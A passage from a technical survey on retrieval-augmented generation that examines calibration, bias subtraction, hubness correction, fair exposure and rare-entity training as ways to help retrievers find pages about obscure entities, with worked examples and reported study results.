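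Leszczynski and colleagues give the example "What team does George Washington play for?", which is about a baseball player. The words "team" and "play" rule out the president, so the target should be a list entirely about the player. But to set that target, the system must already know which Washington the question is about, and a retriever that could work this out would already rank the player's page first. The method also only reorders a longer list from the retriever, so it can't recover a page the retriever missed. It is better suited to truly ambiguous questions, where results about several people with the same name might prompt the generator to ask which one the user means.

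### Making scores match probabilities

A retriever's or reranker's scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the passages that score 0.8 are relevant. To measure this, researchers usually sort passages into bins by score and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of passages in the bin) × |average score in the bin − share relevant in the bin|

Expected calibration error (ECE) can be zero even when the scores for obscure entities are far too high. Suppose 1,000 passages score 0.8, 900 of them for questions about famous entities and 100 for questions about obscure ones. If 765 of the famous group (85%) and 35 of the obscure group (35%) are relevant, then 800 of the 1,000 are relevant and the ECE is zero. Yet the scores are 5 percentage points too low for famous entities and 45 points too high for obscure ones.

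The remedy is to calibrate each popularity band separately. A common method, Platt scaling, converts a raw score z into a probability,

p = σ(a × z + b)

with a and b fitted to labelled examples. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that only adjusts a. A team could fit a separate a and b for each band, which takes far fewer labels than training a retriever. In the example, 100 randomly chosen labelled passages would be enough to estimate the 35% to within about 9 points.

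Calibration alone doesn't find more answers. If every passage's score goes through the same increasing formula, the ranking stays the same. In *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026), temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error from 0.183 to 0.013 on a product-search dataset, while accuracy stayed at 57.1%. Using a separate formula for each band can change the order when a list mixes bands, but not necessarily in favour of obscure pages, since a passage whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.35 moves down the list.

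The benefit would come from abstention. Suppose a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good. Answering is then worthwhile only if

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 3

which means that p must be above 0.75. With the original scores of 0.8, the assistant answers every question. If it is right exactly when its passage is relevant, it gets 35 of 100 questions about obscure entities right and 65 wrong. With scores calibrated by band, it declines all 100, which prevents 65 confident errors but also loses 35 right answers. Real scores vary within a band, so the assistant could still answer the questions whose passages scored highest.

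Shared names make it harder to choose the band. Suppose a question about Abe Lincoln the trombonist retrieves the president's page. If the band depends on the page's subject, the page counts as famous and keeps its high score. The band therefore has to depend on the entity in the question, but the retriever has just misidentified that entity. A cautious system could treat every shared name as obscure, but it would then decline more questions about the president too.

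Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer (2026), in *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers*, measured the calibration of current rerankers on web-search questions with human relevance judgments. They compared ordinary rerankers with "decision models", a type first released in September 2026 that answers questions about a text with probabilities. Qwen3-Reranker-8B, an ordinary reranker, had an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.257. Kev-8B, a decision model built on the same underlying model, had 0.113, and the best decision model, Jev, had 0.075.

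These figures depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When the researchers asked whether a passage was relevant instead of whether it answered the query, and used a slightly looser definition, Jev's ECE rose from 0.075 to 0.224, though its ranking quality hardly changed.

Better calibration also didn't make up for a worse ranking. The researchers kept every passage with a probability of at least 0.5 and scored the set by F1, which rewards keeping relevant passages and leaving out irrelevant ones. Prism-4B, an ordinary reranker, scored 51.0, while Kev-4B scored 42.6 despite being better calibrated. With the largest models, where the two kinds ranked about equally well, the better-calibrated one scored higher (57.2 against 48.3).

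In the most relevant result for obscure entities, recalibration failed. Dinzinger and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to questions from MS MARCO, a large collection of web-search questions with about one passage marked relevant per question, then applied it to test questions with many more relevant passages. The probabilities were far too low, and Qwen3-Reranker-8B's F1 score fell from 46.3 to 7.4. Platt scaling fitted mostly to famous entities could have the opposite problem, giving probabilities that are too high for obscure ones, because searches for them probably return fewer relevant passages. The assistant would then answer when it should decline. Dinzinger and colleagues didn't break their results down by popularity.

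Dinzinger and colleagues also added up the probabilities for each question to estimate how many passages were relevant. Kev-8B's estimates were off by 7.6 passages on average and Qwen3-Reranker-8B's by 12.9, while always guessing the median was off by 8.6. For an obscure entity, an assistant mainly needs to distinguish one relevant passage from none, and this test can't show whether the models could do that because its questions had many relevant passages.

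A relevant passage doesn't guarantee a right answer. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) therefore trains its document scorer to estimate how likely the generator is to answer correctly given the document and a reworded version of the question. That estimate is a better basis for an abstention threshold than relevance. *CalibraRL* (2026) instead calibrates the generator, by penalising wrong answers more when the model is confident in them. It reduced the average expected calibration error by 30.8% across two models and three datasets, but it doesn't change which passages the generator receives.

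### Subtracting an estimated bias

Dense retrievers often rank a passage rewritten by a language model above the human-written original, even though both have the same meaning. In *Perplexity-Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) attribute this to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Text written by language models usually has low perplexity, and they argue that retrievers wrongly treat this as a sign of relevance.

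To correct the scores, the group first estimated how much perplexity affects them. A passage's subject affects both its perplexity and its relevance, so comparing scores across different passages wouldn't isolate the effect of perplexity. The group therefore had Llama 2 rewrite 128 human-written passages that were relevant to training questions, then computed each version's perplexity and retriever score.

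The group used a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts perplexity from the source alone (human or language model), and the second predicts the retriever's score from that predicted perplexity. With only two sources, the resulting coefficient is

β = (average score of rewrites − average score of originals) / (average perplexity of rewrites − average perplexity of originals)

The corrected score for question q and document d is then

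corrected score(q, d) = score(q, d) − β × perplexity(d)

Suppose the rewrites average 0.6 higher in score and 3 lower in perplexity, so β is −0.2. An original with a score of 10 and a perplexity of 12 gets a corrected score of 10 + 2.4 = 12.4. Its rewrite, with a score of 10.6 and a perplexity of 9, gets 10.6 + 1.8 = 12.4, so neither version has an advantage. Perplexity doesn't depend on the question, so a system can compute it once for each document and store it in the index.

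Wang and colleagues tested the correction on six retrievers and three collections, always using coefficients estimated on general web-search questions. The table shows four of the 18 combinations. Bias is the percentage difference in ranking quality between human-written and rewritten passages. It is negative when the retriever favours the rewrites. NDCG@3 measures the ranking quality of the top three results on a scale from 0 to 100.

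| Retriever and collection | Bias before | Bias after | NDCG@3 before | NDCG@3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAS-B, web search | −49.2 | −10.0 | 75.0 | 75.6 |
| ANCE, web search | −21.0 | +35.0 | 69.4 | 67.7 |
| BERT, Covid-19 research | −39.6 | −18.4 | 53.7 | 45.9 |
| BERT, scientific papers | −2.9 | +29.2 | 10.8 | 10.4 |

Ranking quality usually fell only slightly. NDCG@3 rose in four combinations, fell by less than two points in 13, and fell by 7.8 points in one. The larger problem was overcorrection. The bias changed direction in ten combinations, and in five it ended up larger than before. One likely reason is that the effect of perplexity differs between collections. For BERT, the estimated coefficient was −9.32 on web search but only −2.44 on scientific papers, so the correction was nearly four times too strong for scientific papers.

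Xion and Nejdl (2026) dispute that perplexity is the cause. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, they measured perplexity with each retriever's own encoder and checked whether the version with lower perplexity scored higher. It did about half the time, as expected by chance, and only 42.2% of the time for Contriever on a set of scientific claims. Contriever favoured human-written text before training on MS MARCO's relevance labels and LLM-rewritten text afterwards, which suggests that the training data causes the bias.

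If they are right, β measures more than the effect of perplexity. The two-stage regression assumes that rewriting changes a passage's score only through perplexity. If rewriting also changes the score by making the passage shorter or altering its style, β includes those effects too. The correction can still reduce the average advantage of rewrites, but it also reorders human-written passages that differ in perplexity. Because it raises the scores of less predictable text, it might incidentally help obscure entities, whose unusual names are hard to predict, but it would also raise the scores of garbled pages.

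Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tried a correction that doesn't use perplexity. They averaged the difference between the embeddings of rewritten and original passages to find a direction n, which they scaled to length one, and removed it from each passage's embedding v. For a question with embedding q, the score becomes

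q · v − (q · n) × (v · n)

The amount subtracted from a passage therefore depends on the question, whereas Wang and colleagues subtract the same amount from a given passage for every question. Across five retrievers and five collections, removing the direction left 51.2% of the original bias, while the perplexity correction left 64.5%.

Both methods need two versions of the same passage that differ only in the property being corrected. Such pairs can't be made for popularity, because replacing an obscure river with a famous one also changes the facts. The closest substitute is matched pairs of different passages, like those Valentini and colleagues compared.

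### Subtracting a relevance prior

A team could instead subtract the relevance prior, the retriever's learned preference for certain documents whatever the question. The corrected score would be

score(q, d) − λ × log P(R | d)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. If the scores are logarithms of estimated relevance and λ is 1, this divides each page's estimated relevance by its prior. In the earlier example, an obscure page's estimated relevance was only 0.75 times a famous page's because it had half the prior. The full correction raises this ratio to 1.5. With λ at 0.5, it is about 1.06, just enough to put the obscure page first. Real retrievers' scores aren't exact log probabilities, so the team would have to choose λ by testing it.

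The full correction also discards useful information. If a badly formatted sales page has a fiftieth of the prior of an ordinary page, the full correction makes it 50 times as competitive. Practical how-to guides, by contrast, have low priors mainly because annotators seldom label them, according to Valentini and colleagues. A better correction would subtract only the part of the prior associated with a subject's popularity, after accounting for length, formatting and position in the article. Valentini and colleagues don't test any correction.

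Some rerankers already subtract something similar. They use a language model's attention, which measures how strongly the words of the query draw on each document. To remove the part that doesn't depend on the query, they run the model again with an empty query and subtract the result:

corrected score(q, d) = score(q, d) − score(empty query, d)

Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2026), in *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking*, found that this can reduce performance when the prompt includes long, detailed instructions. The second run still includes those instructions, which contain information about which documents are wanted, so the subtraction removes evidence of relevance along with the bias. Including only part of the instructions in the second run restored performance.

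Popularity raises the same difficulty because it is useful evidence when a question is vague. Leszczynski and colleagues even add popularity statistics to the scores in one version of their system.

### Subtracting a hub score

Hubs, the pages that appear in the results for too many questions, also have an advantage that a system can estimate in advance. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) does so by comparing every item with a bank of sample queries. *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval* (2024) uses a particularly simple version:

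corrected score(q, d) = score(q, d) − α × (average score of d with its k most similar sample queries)

*Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) shows that an older method, which normalises each item's scores across queries, also amounts to a fixed adjustment for each item.

The choice of sample questions matters a lot for obscure entities. For example, α might be 0.5 and the sample might contain many questions about the American Colorado River but none about the Argentine one.

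| Question and page | Original score | Average with sample questions | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentine river: glossary of river terms | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Argentine river: its own page | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| American river: its own page | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| American river: page on the Argentine river | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

The correction ranks the right page above the glossary for questions about the Argentine river, but it also ranks the Argentine page first for questions about the American river. The American page scores highly on the sample questions because it answers them, so the method penalises it as popular even when it is the right page. If the sample had equal numbers of questions about each river, the method would penalise their pages more equally.

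Researchers developed these three methods for matching text with images or video, not for finding passages that state facts. For text, *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) reports that reducing hubness improved the embeddings of Sentence-BERT, a widely used family of text models, but this doesn't show that a retriever would find the right page for an obscure entity more often. Madhu and colleagues reduced hubness among web passages by changing how the embedding model combines words, which requires building a new index rather than adjusting the scores of an existing one.

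*When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026) checks text documents for hubness when they enter the collection, mainly to keep out pages an attacker has designed to appear in results for many queries. Its test includes legitimate documents that should pass, among them 1,000 natural hubs and 1,500 definitions and overviews. A correction for popularity bias would also have to avoid demoting such pages when they are the right answers.

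## Does giving documents fairer exposure improve the answers?

Fairer exposure can preserve or slightly improve answers when many documents are useful and the retriever always picks the same few. If only one page has the answer, fairer exposure is more likely to push that page out of the top k. No published study appears to have tested exposure fairness on factual questions about obscure entities. The evidence comes from personalised writing, hospital records and questions with no single right answer.

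### What counts as fair exposure

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define an item's exposure as

exposure(d) = Σ P(d, j) × v(j)

Here P(d, j) is the probability that the system puts item d at position j, v(j) is the share of readers who look at position j, and the sum runs over all positions. If a system always returns the same ranking, every P(d, j) is 0 or 1. Values between 0 and 1 mean that the ranking varies, so different items can appear at the same position.

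Their main example is a hiring site that ranks six applicants. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, so ranking by relevance puts all the men first. If attention falls with position as 1 / log(1 + j), the women get about 45% less exposure on average, although they are only 0.03 less relevant. (The paper gives the difference as 30%, but its formula yields 45%.)

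Singh and Joachims then look for the most relevant rankings that satisfy a fairness rule. One rule gives each group the same average exposure. Others make a group's exposure, or the clicks it receives, proportional to its average relevance. In a near-identical version of the hiring example, equal exposure lowered the ranking quality only from 3.819 to 3.803. But if the women's relevance were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, equal exposure would still produce the same rankings, with an unsuitable applicant in roughly every second place.

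If the groups were pages on famous entities and pages on obscure ones, most factual questions would resemble that last case, because even a good page is almost worthless if it is about the wrong entity. Singh and Joachims mention a similar exception, saying they would not give books strong rights to exposure when a library user is looking for a particular one.

Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, apply fairness to each question separately. For a given question, equally relevant items should get equal exposure on average. If a rule covered all questions together, a system could satisfy it by showing a neglected page for questions the page doesn't answer. Under their principle, showing the Argentine Colorado River's page to people who ask about the American river doesn't make up for leaving it out when people ask about the Argentine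 one.

A fixed ranking always violates this principle when two items are equally relevant, because one has to come first. The ideal system would choose at random among all the rankings that put every relevant item above every irrelevant one. If ε is an item's average exposure in the real system and ε* is its exposure in the ideal one, the distance between the two systems is

Σ (ε − ε*)² = Σ ε² − 2 × Σ (ε × ε*) + Σ ε*²

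The disparity, Σ ε², is high when a few items get most of the exposure. The sum Σ (ε × ε*) measures how much exposure goes to relevant items, and Σ ε*² is constant for a given question.

Kim and Diaz (2025), in *Towards Fair RAG*, adapted this measure to systems that use a language model as the reader. They assume that the generator uses every document in the top k equally and none of the rest, so v(j) is 1 for the first k positions and 0 after that. A document's exposure is then the share of rankings in which it reaches the top k. If 20 documents are useful and k is five, each should appear in a quarter of the rankings. If five or fewer are useful, each should always appear. Kim and Diaz acknowledge that a real generator's attention to a passage varies with its position, which this assumption ignores.

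### Randomising the top five

Kim and Diaz tested whether spreading exposure across documents changes what the generator writes. They counted a document as useful if the generator's output scored higher with that document alone than with no document, so the same document could be useful to one generator but not to another.

They then replaced each fixed ranking with random ones, using Plackett-Luce sampling. This method draws one document at a time, with a chance that depends on the retriever's score s:

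P(d comes next) = exp(s(d)^α) / Σ exp(s^α)

The sum covers the documents not yet drawn, and the scores are rescaled to run from 1 to 2. α sets how random the rankings are. When α is 0, every order is equally likely, and at 8, the system often returns the same top documents every time. Diaz and colleagues had compared a similar form of this sampling with randomly swapping pairs of documents. Sampling gave more relevant results at every level of disparity because it tends to keep high-scoring documents near the top.

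Kim and Diaz tested twelve systems, each pairing one of three retrievers (BM25, SPLADE and Contriever) with one of four generators from Google's Flan family, released in 2022 and 2023. They used the seven tasks of LaMP, a benchmark in which a model uses documents from a person's past to personalise its output. One task is to predict which of two papers a researcher would cite, and another is to write a headline in the style of a particular journalist. For each query and each value of α (1, 2, 4 and 8), they sampled 100 rankings, gave the generator the top five documents from each, and averaged the scores.

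The table averages the published results for the twelve systems on these two tasks. Disparity is 1 for a fixed ranking and 0 for a completely random one. With fixed rankings, the systems' scores averaged 0.54 on citations and 0.31 on headlines.

| Disparity | Change in score, citations | Systems no worse, citations | Change in score, headlines | Systems no worse, headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
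| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.00 | 8 of 12 | +0.02 | 12 of 12 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | +0.01 | 9 of 12 | +0.01 | 12 of 12 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.02 | 5 of 12 | +0.02 | 11 of 12 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | −0.08 | 3 of 12 | +0.02 | 8 of 12 |
| 0.0 to 0.2 | −0.13 | 0 of 12 | −0.09 | 0 of 12 |

Moderate randomisation did little harm and often helped slightly, while nearly uniform sampling made every system worse. Kim and Diaz report similar trends on the other tasks. They suggest that a fixed ranking may repeatedly include distracting documents or leave out useful ones, and that sampling sometimes corrects this.

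The evidence that extreme randomisation does harm is stronger than the evidence that moderate randomisation helps. In the most random band, 21 of the 24 declines were statistically significant. In the other four bands, 11 of 96 differences were significant, ten of them gains, but chance would produce about five significant differences. The absence of a significant decline also doesn't prove that randomisation is safe. On citations, scores fell by an average of 0.08 in the band from 0.2 to 0.4, though none of the individual declines there was significant.

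The bands may also contain different queries, because a query's band depends on how uneven its sampled rankings turned out. Each system has only one baseline score for all bands, so if the queries in one band happened to be easier, randomisation would appear to help in that band.

Useful documents are also unusually easy to find in the headline task. About 31% of its documents were useful, so five chosen at random would include at least one useful document about 84% of the time. By contrast, a question about an obscure village may have only one useful page in all of Wikipedia.

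Kim and Diaz also measured which documents each output drew on by having a model judge whether a document's text supported the output. Fairer retrieval generally spread use more evenly across documents, but the outputs drew on a smaller share of the documents retrieved. That is acceptable when the aim is to give more writers credit, but for an assistant answering a factual question, documents that don't support the answer take up more of the limited space.

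### When only one page has the answer

Kim and Diaz chose personalisation over question answering because factual questions typically have only one or two useful documents. They also removed every LaMP query with only one useful document, since there was no other to treat fairly. These choices make sense in a study of fairness between documents, but they exclude the typical question about an obscure fact.

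Their formula shows what sampling would do to such a question. Suppose a shortlist has 100 pages, of which the only useful one scores 2 and the other 99 score 1.5. (Strictly, the rescaling would give the lowest-scoring page a 1, but this barely changes the result.) With α at 1, the chance that the useful page is drawn first is

e² / (e² + 99 × e^1.5) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 443.69) = 1.6%

It reaches the top five in about 8% of rankings, hardly more than the 5% expected from drawing pages uniformly at random. This rises to 25% when α is 2 and to more than 99.9% when α is 4.

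Sampling looks better when the retriever has underrated the right page. Suppose ten pages about a famous namesake score 2, the right page scores 1.9 and the other 89 pages score 1.5. A fixed ranking puts the right page eleventh, so the generator never receives it. The table shows how often the right page reaches the top five in each case.

| Ranking | Right page scores highest | Right page is eleventh |
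|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100% | 0% |
| Sampled, α = 4 | Over 99.9% | 3% |
| Sampled, α = 2 | 25% | 13% |
| Sampled, α = 1 | 8% | 7% |

With α at 4, sampling recovers a few missed pages and loses almost none that the retriever would have found. With α at 2, the chance of retrieving the right page rises by 13 percentage points when the retriever would have missed it and falls by 75 when the retriever would have found it. That setting would help overall only if near misses of this kind were about six times as common as clear successes. Even when sampling recovers the right page, most or all of the other four passages may be about the famous namesake, so the generator could still answer about that person.

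A larger pool also makes the top-scoring page less likely to be retrieved. If the system sampled from all 21 million Wikipedia passages, and every other passage still scored 1.5, a page with the top score would reach the top five only about 1% of the time, even with α at 4. A practical system would therefore have to sample from a shortlist, as Diaz and colleagues did with the top 100 documents. Like other ways of reordering a shortlist, this can't recover a page the retriever missed.

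The distance formula can even score a worse system as better for such questions. If one page out of 100 is useful and k is five, the ideal system always includes the useful page and rotates the other 99 through the remaining four places. A fixed ranking that always includes the useful page has a distance of 3.84 from this ideal, because it fills those four places with the same irrelevant pages every time. Picking five pages at random has a distance of only 0.91, although it misses the useful page 95% of the time.

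This problem comes from counting all five places equally. Diaz and colleagues assume in their experiments that each position gets half the attention of the one above it. With that weighting, if the useful page is first, the distance is 0.32 for the fixed ranking and 0.97 for the blind draw, so the better system gets the better score. Kim and Diaz avoid being misled by reporting disparity and relevance separately. In this example, the relevance term falls from 1.16 for the fixed ranking to 0.25 for the blind draw, a loss that a team monitoring only disparity would miss.

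### What randomisation did to questions with right answers

The most direct evidence on accuracy comes from a medical study, *Stochastic Retrieval for Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Clinical RAG* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B read a hospital discharge summary and identify the patient's main procedure from four options. They used BM25 to find similar patients and gave the model the procedures those patients had undergone. They tested 4,485 summaries with the same four values of α that Kim and Diaz used, and sampled 100 times for each setting.

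Without retrieval, the model was right 80% of the time. Retrieving the five most similar patients in a fixed ranking raised this to 92%. With mild randomisation (α at 4 or 8), accuracy was about 88%. With heavy randomisation (α at 1 or 2), it was about 79%, which cancelled the whole benefit of retrieval. With 100 retrieved patients and α at 1, accuracy fell to 73%, well below the result without retrieval.

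Lunardi and colleagues describe the loss at well-chosen settings as negligible. That is roughly true with 15 or more retrieved patients, where mild randomisation lowered performance by only one to three points. With five patients, errors rose by about half, which is a serious increase in a hospital. Many similar patients could be useful in this task, so randomisation would probably do more harm on a question that only one page answers.

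The study also measured how closely the retrieved patients reflected the whole collection, which was 57% men and 43% women. A score of 0 is a perfect match. With five patients retrieved, the fixed ranking scored 0.324 for gender, sampling with α at 4 scored 0.199, and sampling with α at 1 scored 0.175. Some mismatch is unavoidable because five patients can't be split exactly 57 to 43.

Accuracy hardly differed between groups even when exposure was uneven. With the fixed ranking of five patients, the model was about one point more accurate for women than for men. Uneven exposure therefore doesn't necessarily lead to uneven accuracy, and correcting it may not prevent any errors. Models are much less accurate about obscure entities than about popular ones, but a more even mix of pages would close that gap only if the added pages had the answers.

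The model had to choose one of the four options and couldn't decline. The study therefore measures accuracy but not confident errors.

### Balancing groups

Plackett-Luce sampling starts from the retriever's scores, so any bias in those scores carries over. Tikoo (2026), in *Towards FairRAG*, found this with 4,800 short Wikipedia biographies, half of them about women, covering 48 fields. Tikoo asked GPT-4o-mini for role models or leading figures in a field. Each of four ranking methods chose five biographies from a shortlist of 50, in 80 trials per method.

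| Ranking | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of people cited | People correctly cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Plackett-Luce sampling | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| Forced exposure | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Representative sampling | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

Sampling did not increase women's exposure, because the scores already favoured men. Forced exposure reserves about half the places for each group and fills them with that group's highest-scoring biographies. It more than doubled women's share of exposure without reducing correct citations, but their share stayed below half because Tikoo's measure gives less weight to lower places. Representative sampling draws biographies at random but keeps adjusting the odds towards equal exposure. It made exposure nearly equal, but correct citations fell by 25.5 percentage points.

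These results suggest that a quota filled by score is safer than changing the odds of a random draw. For shared names, this would mean reserving one place for the best page about a less popular bearer of the name. The other four places could still follow the original ranking, so the change would usually do little harm. But "correctly cited" means only that the model named people from its documents and cited them properly. Tikoo did not check whether the descriptions were true. The task also allows many acceptable answers, since a field has many possible role models.

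The generator may have a bias of its own, in which case balanced documents may not lead to balanced answers. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measured bias as the share of outputs favouring one group minus the share favouring the other. They found that the bias of the whole system approximately follows

system bias = s × retriever bias + generator bias

where s is how sensitive the generator is to the retrieved document. They trained 120 versions of a small embedding model to have different gender or political biases. They then connected 40 of these to six language models, making 240 systems that each retrieved one document per question.

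With the largest generator, Llama 405B, and the original retriever, the gender bias was −0.64, so about 18% of answers named women. For the answers to name women and men equally often, the retriever's bias had to be +0.32, with about two-thirds of its documents about women. With a neutral retriever, more answers would still have named men than women.

The retraining did little harm to general retrieval quality. On a standard set of search tests, the original embedding model scored 0.526, the versions retrained to balance gender scored 0.519 to 0.528, and those retrained to balance politics scored 0.481 to 0.526. Stronger retraining lowered accuracy on a small set of factual questions, so its strength has to be limited.

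The same idea could apply to popularity, since generators also remember famous entities better. But Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that have good answers from either group, such as a request for a famous athlete. Adding obscure athletes can make a list with too many famous ones fairer, but making the opposite mistake about the American river doesn't correct a wrong answer about the Argentine one.

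In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to several documents at once by giving each position its own sensitivity. Their method, FARO, searches for the most relevant documents whose predicted effect keeps the system's overall bias between −0.1 and 0.1. They tested four open models with two, three or five documents on 200 political questions and 220 questions about notable women and men. Each question had two equally acceptable answers.

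The measured bias fell within the limits in 17 of 24 combinations. For Llama with five documents, FARO reduced the gender bias from −0.66 to −0.13, just outside the limits. For Qwen with five documents, it reduced the political bias from −0.42 to −0.04, with relevance at 0.88, where 1 is the best available. The limits apply to the average over all questions, so an imbalance on one question can cancel the opposite imbalance on another, which is reasonable for opinions but not for facts.

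A refusal counts as zero bias in this study. Without retrieval, Mistral refused every question in the gender test, so it scored perfectly. Zhao and colleagues point out that such a system isn't fair, because it gives no answers. Retrieval made refusals less common. Gemma refused 89% of the political questions without documents and 33.5% with five. For obscure facts, a similar fall would be an improvement only if the extra answers were correct, and the study's questions had no correct answers to check against.

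*Fair RAG* (Haque, Fu and colleagues, 2026) corrects both the retriever and the generator. The system first reorders documents so that, however many are taken from the top of the list, their mix of groups stays close to a target. It then estimates the remaining imbalance and slightly adjusts the generator's output scores, mainly when two answers have similar scores. In a test of occupation classification, it had the smallest difference between groups of any method compared and largely preserved the usefulness of the output.

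Haque and colleagues can also adjust the system for equal opportunity. In their test, people with a given occupation should be recognised as having it equally often, whichever group they belong to. Unlike equal exposure, this criterion takes account of whether the output is right.

None of these four studies grouped documents by popularity, which Dehghan and McDonald did when they measured how unevenly retrieval helps different subjects. The studies show that retrieval can change which groups appear in an answer, but they don't show that this makes answers about obscure entities more truthful.

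### When it could help with obscure facts

Fair exposure can help most when several pages are useful, the retriever finds them all, and a fixed cut-off keeps excluding the same ones. Suppose someone asks which films a little-known director made, and eight equally relevant pages each describe a different film. A fixed top five always omits the same three films, while a fair system shows each page five-eighths of the time.

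Each answer would still omit three films. Random sampling omits different films in different rankings, so it helps people who compare several answers more than those who ask once. Retrieving eight pages would solve the problem for everyone if the generator can handle them.

With random rankings, the same user might also get a correct answer one day and a confident error the next. Singh and Joachims suggest linking the random choice to a user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same ranking. But in the earlier example with one useful page and α at 2, three-quarters of users would then get a ranking without that page every time they asked.

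For questions with one right page, equal hit rates are a better goal than equal exposure. The Argentine river's page should almost always reach the generator when someone asks about that river, but it is seldom needed for questions about the American one. If people ask about the American river a hundred times as often, its page should get far more exposure overall. The retriever is still fair to the Argentine river if it finds each river's page equally reliably for questions about that river.

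## Do methods aimed directly at rare entities work better?

Methods designed for rare entities have stronger evidence than the corrections from recommender research, mainly because they have been tested on obscure facts. Training a retriever on extra questions about rare entities raised its hit rate and the accuracy of the answers. The other methods mostly improved retrieval, and few studies checked the generated answers.

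### More training questions

*RPDR* creates training questions by putting facts from Wikidata into templates. It keeps a question if BM25's top 1,000 passages contain the answer. For the PopQA test, this produced about 86,000 questions, none about facts that PopQA uses.

A filter then selects the questions that should be easiest to learn. Contriever turns a text x into an embedding φ(x), and a second model tries to reconstruct the text from the embedding alone. If x̂ is the reconstruction, its score is

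S = 1 − ‖φ(x̂) − φ(x)‖² / ‖φ(x)‖²

which is 1 when the reconstruction has the same embedding as the original. Both the entity in the question and the answer have to survive this round trip. About 22,000 questions passed, and Contriever then trained further on them.

Before this training, Contriever's top result for "In what city was John XIX born?" was a passage about John X, a patriarch born in 1955. Afterwards, it was a passage about John XIX, an eleventh-century pope born in Rome. The table shows top-10 hit rates (%) on PopQA for Contriever with different extra training.

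| Extra training | Obscure | Middle | Famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 53.3 | 80.0 |
| 22,000 synthetic questions chosen at random | 66.8 | 70.0 | 82.7 |
| All 86,000 synthetic questions | 72.1 | 71.9 | 73.4 |
| 22,000 filtered questions | 74.5 | 76.8 | 81.3 |

Training on the filtered questions cut the gap between famous and obscure entities from 27.7 points to 6.8 without lowering the hit rate for famous ones. Training on all 86,000 questions helped obscure entities almost as much but lowered the hit rate for famous ones by 6.6 points.

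Part of the gain probably comes from practice with PopQA's question types, since the synthetic questions use similar templates. The gain was slightly larger for entities of middling popularity than for obscure ones, which fits that explanation.

The size of the improvement also depends on what counts as a hit. *RPDR* reports both a lenient measure, which checks for the words of the answer, and a strict one, which accepts only the opening paragraph of the right entity's Wikipedia page. On the strict measure, *RPDR*'s lead over NV-Embed on obscure entities shrinks from 19.5 points to 2.5. Contriever without extra training also overtakes BM25, 61.2% to 54.3%, so BM25's advantage on obscure entities may partly reflect the lenient measure. The strict measure is imperfect too, because the opening paragraph doesn't always contain the answer.

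Better retrieval led to more correct answers. With GPT-3.5 as the generator, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 29.7% to 41.4% for obscure entities but hardly changed for famous ones (52.7% to 52.1%). With LLaMA-3 8B, accuracy on obscure entities rose by only 6 points, although the hit rate rose by 22.

The researchers also trained Contriever on the same number of questions about entities of all kinds, to test whether the rarity of the training entities mattered. The table shows the percentage of questions LLaMA-3 8B answered correctly.

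| Extra training | PopQA, obscure | PopQA, famous | EntityQuestions, obscure | EntityQuestions, famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 39.1 | 21.8 | 30.2 |
| Random questions, all entities | 23.3 | 42.1 | 22.6 | 33.7 |
| Random questions, rare entities | 25.2 | 42.0 | 27.4 | 32.4 |
| Filtered questions, rare entities | 29.8 | 41.8 | 30.1 | 33.9 |

Training on questions about rare entities improved results for obscure subjects more than training on questions about all entities, by 1.9 points on PopQA and 4.8 on EntityQuestions. But *RPDR* counts an entity as rare if its Wikipedia page has fewer than a million views a month, which includes nearly every page, so the two sets of training questions may not have differed much. On PopQA, filtering the questions made a bigger difference than restricting them to rare entities. Nobody tried training on filtered questions about common entities,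 which might have worked just as well.

The filter also excludes some of the entities that most need help. In a sample of 50 failed searches, 72% involved names with complex structures or rare characters, such as "Ern Noskó". The second model can't reconstruct such names, so they never enter the training data. BM25 handles them better, and adding a classifier that sends each question to either BM25 or the trained retriever raised the hit rate for obscure entities on PopQA from 74.5% to 79.1%.

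The training questions also pair rare subjects with familiar answers, so they do little to correct retrievers' tendency to favour passages with expected answers.

### More text in the index

*With Argus Eyes* leaves the retriever alone and adds text to the documents. Its method, ARGUS, first estimates which entities a retriever is likely to miss. The measure is the Retrieval Probability Score,

RPS(x) = (1 / number of related entities) × Σ hit(x, t)

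where the sum runs over the entities t that Wikidata links to entity x. For a Romanesque church, one of these might be Romanesque architecture. The opening paragraph of that subject's Wikipedia page serves as the query, and the retriever ranks the church's opening paragraph among 800 candidates, the rest of which have no link to the query's subject. The hit is 1 if the church makes the top k and 0 otherwise.

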